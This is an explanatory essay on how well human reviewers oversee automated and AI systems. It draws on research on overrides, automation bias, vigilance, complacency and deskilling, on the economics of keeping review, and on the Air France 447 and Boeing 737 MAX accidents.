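Suppose a machine is right with probability p. A reviewer looks at each output and overrides a share h of the wrong ones and a share f of the right ones. When the reviewer replaces a wrong output, the replacement is right with probability r. Accuracy with the reviewer is then

p(1 – f) + (1 – p)hr

which is higher than p only if

(1 – p)hr > pf

The left side represents the errors the reviewer corrects, and the right side represents the right decisions she makes wrong. Suppose software recommends 10,000 doses in a hospital and 95 per cent of them are right. A pharmacist who overrides half of the 500 wrong doses and picks a correct replacement 80 per cent of the time corrects 200. For her review to reduce errors overall, she must make fewer than 200 of the 9,500 right doses wrong, so f, the share of right doses she makes wrong, must stay below about 2.1 per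 cent. If the software improves to 99 per cent and she overrides and replaces wrong doses at the same rates, she corrects 40 of the 100 wrong doses. She must then make fewer than 40 of the 9,900 right doses wrong, or about 0.4 per cent.

The calculation assumes that overriding a right output always makes it wrong. This is true of a yes-or-no decision, where r also equals 1 because the only alternative to a wrong answer is the right one. The assumption is too pessimistic if the pharmacist's override only sends the dose to a colleague who may restore it, or if several doses would be acceptable.

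Few reviewers seem to be as selective as the formula requires. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person kept that judgement in 66 per cent of cases where the AI was right and 80 per cent of cases where it was wrong. Combined with how often each kind of disagreement occurred, these rates give an f of about 0.18 and an h of about 0.45, which means the reviewers repaired about 10 of every 100 decisions and spoiled about 14. This is an average, and in some datasets people with advice beat the AI.

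Berger and colleagues had a person and an AI judge each case separately. When they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer decided. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. By a rough calculation, the second person corrected about six of the AI's decisions in every 100 and spoiled about six others, so the result was about as accurate as the AI alone but took more labour. The arrangement was also worse than advice at stopping the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the second person decided against it only 47 per cent of the time.

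The other terms in the formula can also be lower than expected. A reviewer may know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one, which lowers r. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions where an AI had low confidence and found that people who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right only 28.9 per cent of the time. If r were that low for the pharmacist checking 95-per-cent-accurate software, the limit on f would fall from 2.1 to about 0.8 per cent. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, lowers h.

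Judges who set bail use such a veto in real cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where an algorithm estimated the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime if released, and judges could override its recommendation. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse just for releasing more people. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it by using the fact that similar defendants were assigned to different judges almost at random.

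The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges tended to detain more low-risk defendants after hearing about a violent crime committed by someone else on release. A court that stopped all judges from overriding the algorithm would improve its average decision but lose the contribution of its best judges. It could instead allow overrides only by judges with a good record, if it could collect enough cases to identify them.

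Judges also have a personal reason to agree with a machine. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail cases in which judges received a recommendation for some decisions but not others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. She thinks this fits the idea that a mistake harms a judge less when the judge can put some of the blame on the recommendation.

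All of these calculations treat one error as being as bad as another. Suppose the pharmacist checking the 99-per-cent-accurate software repairs 40 doses and spoils 99. The number of wrong doses rises from 100 to 159. But if a spoiled dose means an hour's delay and one of the 40 repaired doses would have killed a patient, the hospital should keep her. With costs included, the condition becomes

(1 – p)hr × harm avoided per repair > pf × harm caused per spoiled output

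In this example, the veto reduces total harm if the average correction prevents more than about 2.5 times as much harm as the average mistaken override causes. It can therefore make sense to keep a person who lowers average accuracy, but only if that person catches the catastrophic errors. A pharmacist may easily spot a dose a hundred times too large but miss a lethal interaction between two ordinary doses. Mistaken overrides must also do little harm. A veto that only lets the pharmacist delay a dose is safer than one that lets her choose a different dose, though in an emergency a delay can also kill.

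### How much review can people afford?

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and an organisation sends 10 per cent of them to people, who spend two minutes on each. The work per hour is

1,000 × 0.10 × 2 minutes = 200 minutes

which takes 200 ÷ 60 = 3.3 full-time reviewers. They would need to work without breaks, and if the agent runs day and night, every shift needs as many. If the agent speeds up to 10,000 actions an hour, the organisation needs 33. If it employs only one reviewer for the original 100 cases, that person has 36 seconds for each.

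If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and a reviewer checks a random 100 of them, the other 900 go through unseen. If 1 per cent of all actions are wrong, the agent makes ten errors an hour, and the reviewer sees one of them on average. If she catches half of the errors she sees, she catches about one every two hours and misses the other 19 made in that time.

Reviewers can do better by choosing what to look at. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, suggest treating an agent's recent mistakes as a warning of more, since a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then draw a wrong conclusion from the result. In two sets of records of agents at work, taking earlier errors into account improved their predictions of errors. The test sessions in one set contained only 52 errors, and they call the analysis exploratory. They also simulated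 a manager who moves work between people and an AI. Human control gave the best quality at the highest cost, full autonomy gave the lowest quality at the lowest cost, and a policy that switched between the two fell in between. The simulation assumed that the manager sees each error promptly, which is often difficult.

Cost can be a reason to leave people out of a decision even when they would improve it. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used radiologists' diagnoses to work out when a person should take part. When the radiologists' time was assumed to cost nothing, involving them in selected cases scored about 0.025 higher than the best fixed way of working, on a scale where a perfect diagnosis scores 1. As the assumed cost of their time rose, the best policy became using the AI alone.

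Saving money on reviewers' salaries is reasonable if the organisation has accounted for the harm from extra errors and the cost of keeping some people who can still do the work. Accountants see the salaries every month, but they may not see the harm of having no fallback until the system fails. The hospital that cut its drug stock to reduce storage costs made the same kind of saving.

### Rivals who have already automated

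An organisation may have counted all of this correctly and still drop human review because its competitors have. Imagine two lenders, A and B, which each earn 6 million pounds a year from half the market. Human review of loan decisions costs a lender 1 million. Without it, bad loans and compensation cost 2 million, so review is worth having. But review also slows the answer. If only one lender drops it, that lender takes 3 million of business from the other. Their yearly profits, in millions, are:

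| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 7 |
| **A drops review** | A 7, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

Lender A earns more by dropping review whatever lender B does: 7 instead of 5 if B keeps review, and 4 instead of 2 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop review and earn 4 each, although both would prefer the 5 each they earned before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lender believes that the machine is safe to use unchecked, and a manager who correctly warns of the danger may still lose the argument.

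Making review cheaper doesn't break this deadlock. Even if review were free, a lender that dropped it alone would earn 7 million instead of 6 million. Making review faster can work, because lenders are tempted to drop review by the customers they would win from each other. If dropping it won less than 1 million of business from the other lender, each would do better to keep it. The lenders might speed up review by sending only the doubtful applications to human reviewers.

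A lender also does better to keep review, whatever its rival does, if dropping it means paying more than 2 million in fines or in liability to customers it has harmed. The regulator then has to know whether the review is real, because a lender could employ one person to approve every recommendation in two seconds, report that a human makes each decision, and keep nearly all the speed. An inspector could test this by slipping some obviously wrong recommendations into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

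The lenders could also reach an understanding without a regulator, because they compete year after year. If A drops review, B can do the same the following year. A would then earn 2 million more in the first year, and 1 million less in every later year, than if both had kept review. That prospect deters A unless it values next year's profit at less than two-thirds of this year's. The understanding also requires each lender to see what the other is doing, and competition law may limit what they can agree to.

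All of this assumes that the lenders pay for their own mistakes. If borrowers bear the 2 million in harm, each lender earns 6 million without review and 5 million with it, so the lenders have no shared interest in keeping it. Customers who can see the difference might still pay for review. If they don't, a law has to require review or make the lenders pay for the harm. Such a law is cheaper to follow while the lenders still employ people who know how to judge a loan.

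## Why do human supervisors miss errors and lose skill?

A law can make a lender keep its human reviewers, but the reviewers still have to catch the machine's mistakes. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of why this is so hard. It deals mainly with industrial plants where a computer ran normal operations and a person was supposed to take over when something went wrong.

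### How automation makes the human job harder

Bainbridge wrote that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Routine work is usually the easiest to specify, so the computer does it while the operator monitors the computer and handles faults and emergencies.

Operators who only supervise an automated system don't get the practice they need for the hard cases. An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far the other way and sends the output swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. He takes over only when something is already wrong, which is when he needs more skill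 than usual, and he may be unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own clumsiness.

Knowledge also fades without frequent use. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying something and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace this. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has been watching a quiet screen and must act within a minute has not had that preparation.

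When Bainbridge was writing, supervisors had once run their plants by hand, and she reported a concern that the new automated systems depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. If so, a system's good safety record in its first ten years is weak evidence about the next ten, when its supervisors will never have done the work themselves.

An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than a person or weighs more information, then asks a person to check its decisions. The person cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible, which is too strong when the person knows something the computer doesn't, as the best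 bail judges apparently did.

Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, a controller may hold the temperature steady by pumping harder, so the display looks normal until the pump reaches its limit. By then the operator may have very little time to act.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her short paper relied mostly on reasoning, supported by a few studies. She noted exceptions, such as operators who get plenty of practice because they deal with alarms all day. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there to stop them.

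*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's reasoning to the engineers who try to protect systems from human error. They tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate, but few of their remedies, such as procedures and training, would work without it. Bainbridge had similarly pointed out that companies train operators to follow instructions, then expect them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

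### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She was citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had studied why radar operators missed signals during the Second World War. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the watcher had to press a key. Watchers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 per cent in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly during the rest of the two-hour session.

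People who had been watching for two hours still caught almost three-quarters of the jumps. That rate would be good enough for checking a spam filter but not for supervising a nuclear reactor. Real supervisors also have a harder task in one respect, because Mackworth's signals came every two and a half minutes on average, while a good automated system may run for months without a serious error. Later researchers found similar declines in attention among people supervising semi-automated trains and industrial processes.

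Complacency means checking a system less because it has usually been right. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

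After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, however, people did it very well at any level of reliability. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other things to do. An employer who gives a supervisor more work because she looks idle may make her worse at catching failures.

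Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that it may be sensible to check a reliable machine less often, and that researchers should call people complacent only if they check less than they should. Suppose a hospital pharmacist spends two minutes checking each dose that software recommends, and catches every error she checks. If one dose in 100 is wrong, she finds an error for every 200 minutes of checking, but if one in 10,000 is wrong, she finds one for every 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work. Unless the errors are very harmful, the hospital could probably use her time better.

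But the hospital may have bought the software on the understanding that a pharmacist would catch its mistakes, and it loses that protection once she sensibly stops looking. The error rate can also change after an update or when a new drug arrives, and she would need to keep checking to find out.

### Believing the machine over the evidence

People can also look at the right information and still follow the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this automation bias on students performing a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right.

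Users responded to only 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without an aid responded to 97 per cent. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission. Users also made errors of commission, following the aid about 65 per cent of the time when it recommended an action that the instruments contradicted.

These figures cover only events on which the aid was wrong, so they do not show that people are better off without one. If users respond to every event that the aid does report, and it reports a share *a* of all events, their overall response rate is

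a + 0.59(1 – a)

This is higher than the unaided 97 per cent only if *a* is above about 0.93. Under these assumptions, people would do better with no aid than with one that catches 90 per cent of events.

Experience or a second reviewer may not solve the problem. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts and can affect team decisions, and the review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

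People who stop making decisions may also understand less about what is going on. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task with five levels of computer help, from none to full automation. When the computer failed, people who had poorly understood the situation took longer to decide what to do. Full automation reduced people's understanding of the situation more than their perception of the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

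*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments on a Volvo test track in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking straight at the object.

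These drivers had noticed the obstacle but apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road would not have detected a problem. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since people on a test track might assume that the researchers would keep them safe, though most of the drivers did avoid such a crash. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, drivers using partial automation also responded to hazards later than they did when driving themselves. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent.

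### Accepting an AI's answer

Aircraft aids and self-driving cars give people instructions or act for them. A chatbot can also supply an explanation, which may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on how people use such answers. They collected 9,593 trials from 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample.

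Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat alone cost $1.10.

Participants with access to an AI could consult ChatGPT as often as they wished or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short explanation. The choice was random, so Shaw and Nave could measure the effect of good and bad advice on similar questions.

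The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of them without AI. Those without it answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access scored 71.0 per cent when the AI was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions, and when they did, they followed correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. Access also raised their average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

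The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. The third paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with entry into a $20 lottery, and told them immediately after each question whether they were right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover people who used the AI at least twice, while the "no AI" column comes from one question that everyone answered without it.

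| Condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second experiment, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second experiment, 30-second limit | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but people who used a correct AI under time pressure did far better than people who answered alone with no time limit. Handing over a decision can therefore be very useful when time is short, if the machine is right. Time pressure did not reliably change how well people told good advice from bad.

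Payment and feedback helped people resist bad advice. Participants who received both rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent for those who received neither, and followed correct answers slightly more often. Shaw and Nave tested the two together, so they could not tell which one mattered. Bad advice still lowered scores among participants who received both. They scored 45.5 per cent when the AI was wrong, including those who rarely used it, while people in the same condition scored 64.2 per cent without AI.

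### Did people really stop thinking?

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from deliberately using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. Across the experiments, when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1 per cent of the time.

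However, following a wrong answer does not prove that somebody surrendered. The AI's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway, and in the first experiment people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. Some participants may have thought about a puzzle, made the usual mistake and been pleased to see the AI give the same answer.

The effect on accuracy gives a better idea of how much judgement people lost. In the first experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although people consulted the AI on only 52.8 per cent of those questions. If the AI affected only people who consulted it, their accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time, and in roughly a third of those cases they would otherwise have answered correctly. The loss of judgement was therefore large, but much smaller than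 one would infer from the 80 per cent figure alone.

Accepting an AI's answers can also be a good policy. If participants kept behaving in the same way while the AI was right with probability *a*, their accuracy would be

0.71a + 0.315(1 – a)

Whenever the AI is right more than about 36 per cent of the time, this exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people achieved alone. An organisation might correctly conclude that access to such an AI improves its employees' work, but that improvement does not mean the employees can catch the AI's errors.

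Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were more resistant. The experiment tested ordinary people on puzzles, so it can't establish whether trained supervisors would also be more resistant. A radiologist has years of practice with scans, and may have earlier images and a colleague to consult. She is also responsible for a patient, while the participants had at most small payments and entries in a $20 lottery at stake. Shaw and Nave point out that their study, a preprint, covers a narrow kind of reasoning and a single session.

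A trained supervisor might also do worse in some respects. Real systems are usually right far more than half the time, which gives people less reason to check. These systems may also make mistakes that look unlike any human mistake, so knowing the common human errors doesn't help supervisors catch them. Measuring the net effect of these differences would require experiments with professionals using their usual tools.

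Other experiments suggest that the basic problem extends beyond this test. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people became less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accurate answers. This matters for oversight because a supervisor who says "I don't know" can ask someone else to look. The AI in that experiment was almost always wrong, so the result may differ with a reliable one.

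*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* compared two ways of helping people with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy on the 46 questions it had got right but made no meaningful difference on the other 76. Asking people to answer smaller parts of each question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not produce this gap between the two sets of questions. This method protected people from the AI's wrong answers but also deprived them of its correct ones, and on the 46 questions the AI had got right, they scored about 25 percentage points lower than people who saw its answers.

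### Rejecting a machine that is better

Supervisors can also trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In their experiments, people could base their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

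Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, since someone may trust a machine greatly at first and lose that trust after seeing it make an obvious error.

This makes it hard to improve oversight by warning people about mistakes. If a pharmacist hears about one terrible recommendation and starts rejecting good ones, patients may suffer more than before. The feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was more useful because it came after every answer, so people saw when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong. Supervisors who get feedback only after an occasional disaster have less chance to learn when to trust the machine.

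Having some control can also make people more willing to use an algorithm. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues reported that people were more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing small adjustments is an easy way to persuade people to use a good model. A company could use the same method to make employees comfortable with a bad one, by giving them a veto too limited to correct its errors.

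### What happens to skill?

Even a supervisor who stays alert and keeps an open mind may lose the ability to do a task unaided once it is automated. This loss, called deskilling, weakens control because the supervisor becomes worse at judging the machine's output and the organisation can no longer rely on people to do the task if the machine fails.

Airline pilots are a useful test of skill loss because they may spend years watching an autopilot fly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of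 their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

This result supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected both physical and mental skills to deteriorate, but the pilots had mostly kept their physical skills. Casner and colleagues also found that pilots who more often thought about unrelated things while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. This suggests that a supervisor could preserve some skill by continuing to think through the job. But the study did not measure the same pilots before and after years of using automation, and 16 pilots are too few to show much about how common the problem is.

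It also suggests that an employer can test the wrong skill. A pilot who lands smoothly by hand in a simulator may still be unable to work out where the aircraft is after the map fails.

Researchers have recently found possible deskilling among doctors who use AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI marks suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

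The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648). If deskilling caused the drop, doctors examining 1,000 similar patients without AI would now find adenomas in about 60 fewer of them than before.

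The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they did not randomly assign doctors or patients to AI. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been healthier than those in the first. Seasonal changes or another trend could also have contributed. The review found no other direct evidence on whether AI causes doctors to lose skills, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution in interpreting the study.

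Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively because they were used to the computer pointing things out. If so, they might recover quickly by practising without it. The study's results don't show which explanation is right, but either would cause trouble whenever the AI was unavailable.

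The AI may still benefit patients overall. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that many randomised trials and meta-analyses found higher adenoma detection with AI, particularly for very small growths. Researchers do not yet know whether finding more of these reduces deaths from cancer, and doctors using AI also remove more growths that are probably harmless. Suppose AI raises detection by six percentage points when it is on and lowers it by six when it is off. A hospital that uses it in 90 per cent of examinations gains 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 6 = 4.8 points on average, even as it becomes less able to do without the system.

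Training with AI might even improve doctors' later work. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined six doctors performing independently and reported better results among those who had trained with AI. An AI that points to growths could teach beginners what to look for, even if it also encourages experts to stop searching for themselves. But six doctors are too few to settle the question, and the researchers used existing records instead of randomly assigning trainees to a method.

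### Learning a skill with AI

Experiments on education can compare people with and without AI more fairly. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot improved practice scores by 48 per cent, but on a later exam where nobody could use AI, its users scored 17 per cent lower than the students who had practised without AI. The version with hints improved practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later loss.

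Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library, then tested their understanding. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those who could not, and did not finish significantly faster. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn more than those who only had it write the code.

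Both experiments show that people can finish a task without learning how to do it, but neither shows that people lose a skill they already have. The results are closer to Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators. A company may notice little change while its older programmers still review the AI's code, then discover when they retire that nobody has learned enough to replace them.

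People with little skill may also find it hard to reduce their dependence. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software students who stopped checking what an AI produced. One student said the AI began changing many things at once in unfamiliar parts of a project, and the student could not tell whether it was on the right track. Students who got stuck asked the AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. Some felt ashamed of relying on it, and the researchers thought this shame gave them less reason to stop. The students' own accounts describe how a lack of knowledge can both result from dependence and increase it, but they cannot show how common this is.

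Go offers an encouraging contrast, because professional players made better decisions and more new moves after computers surpassed the best humans. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) found this by analysing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers could not randomly assign access to AI, so the study can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but professionals could easily learn from it by comparing their own moves with a stronger player's. They also had a strong reason to keep practising, because they still had to play tournament games without the computer.

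## What happens when people suddenly have to take over?

Unlike professional Go players, who know before a tournament that they will play without a computer's help, pilots, traders and airline schedulers may not find out that they have to take over until the automated system has failed. They then have to do its work while figuring out what went wrong.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French agency that investigates air accidents, gives the following times:

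- 2:10:05. Ice crystals have probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects, and the copilot who takes over pulls the nose up.
- 2:10:16. The other copilot says, "we've lost the speeds".
- 2:10:51. A stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up.
- 2:11:42. The captain returns. The aircraft has climbed to 38,000 feet and is now falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
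- 2:14:28. It hits the sea, killing everyone on board.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The crew noticed within seconds that they had lost the autopilot and the speed readings, and the controls still worked. But their judgement failed, because they never recognised the stall.

At first, the pilots needed to do very little. BEA simulated the first minute without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed only slightly. None of the speed displays was wrong for more than about a minute, so a pilot who did little except keep the wings level would probably have got his instruments back. Instead, the copilot pulled up, which slowed the aircraft and left less time before harm. In less than a minute, the aircraft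 was outside its safe flight limits. BEA thought that by about 2:12, only a very determined crew who understood the situation might have saved it.

BEA could only suggest why he pulled up. He may have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished and came back several times, at one point indicating a climb of 6,000 feet a minute. Crews are supposed to switch them off under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for that procedure.

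The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wings' angle to the air, so the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose a little, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake, when it was necessary to end the stall.

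Neither copilot on Air France flight 447 had practised flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in a simulator at low altitude, where they expected them and had prepared their response. The experiments on attention and skill give reason to expect trouble in a sudden handover, but the airline had also never taught these pilots part of what they needed. The aviation industry knew that ice could block the probes. Airbus and Air France had decided to fit a different model, and the airline modified its first aircraft the day before flight 447 departed. The European regulator had reviewed the problem and decided not to require the change.

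### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike the Air France pilots, who had lost their automation, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to overcome automation that was still running. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

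MCAS used one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle seemed too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. Pilots call adjusting this surface "trimming". A pilot could interrupt MCAS and trim the nose back up with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again about five seconds after the pilot let go. Two cut-out switches disconnected the electric trim, after which the pilots had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

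Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that differed from the right one by about 21 degrees. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, includes these events, given here in local time:

- 6:20. As the aircraft takes off, the captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall that is not happening. The two pilots' displays show different speeds and altitudes.
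- 6:22. The crew retract the flaps, and the automatic trim pushes the nose down for about ten seconds. The crew extend the flaps again.
- 6:25. The flaps are in again and MCAS resumes. It activates 21 times in just over five minutes, and each time the crew trim the nose back up.
- 6:30:48. The captain asks the first officer to take control.
- 6:31:46. The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute from about 3,000 feet. It crashes seconds later, killing all 189 people on board.

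The captain kept the aircraft flying by countering MCAS each time, but he did not disconnect it. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he found more than three minutes after the captain first asked for its opening steps. The bad speed readings and the nose-down trim had the same cause, but the crew treated only the speed readings as the problem. The captain then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. From 6:31, the automatic trim pushed the nose down for 23 seconds in total, while the first officer trimmed it up for only ten. By the end, he was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force.

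This crew also misjudged the situation, but they had been given much less information. According to Newser's *737 Max Sensor Faulted in Lion Air Crash*, the flight manual and crew training did not mention MCAS, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would know how to respond if the nose dipped without their command.

A different crew had saved the same aircraft on its previous flight. Their control column also shook and the nose kept dropping. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain, who did not know that MCAS existed, turned off the electric trim with the cut-out switches and regained control. When he later turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he switched it off and flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

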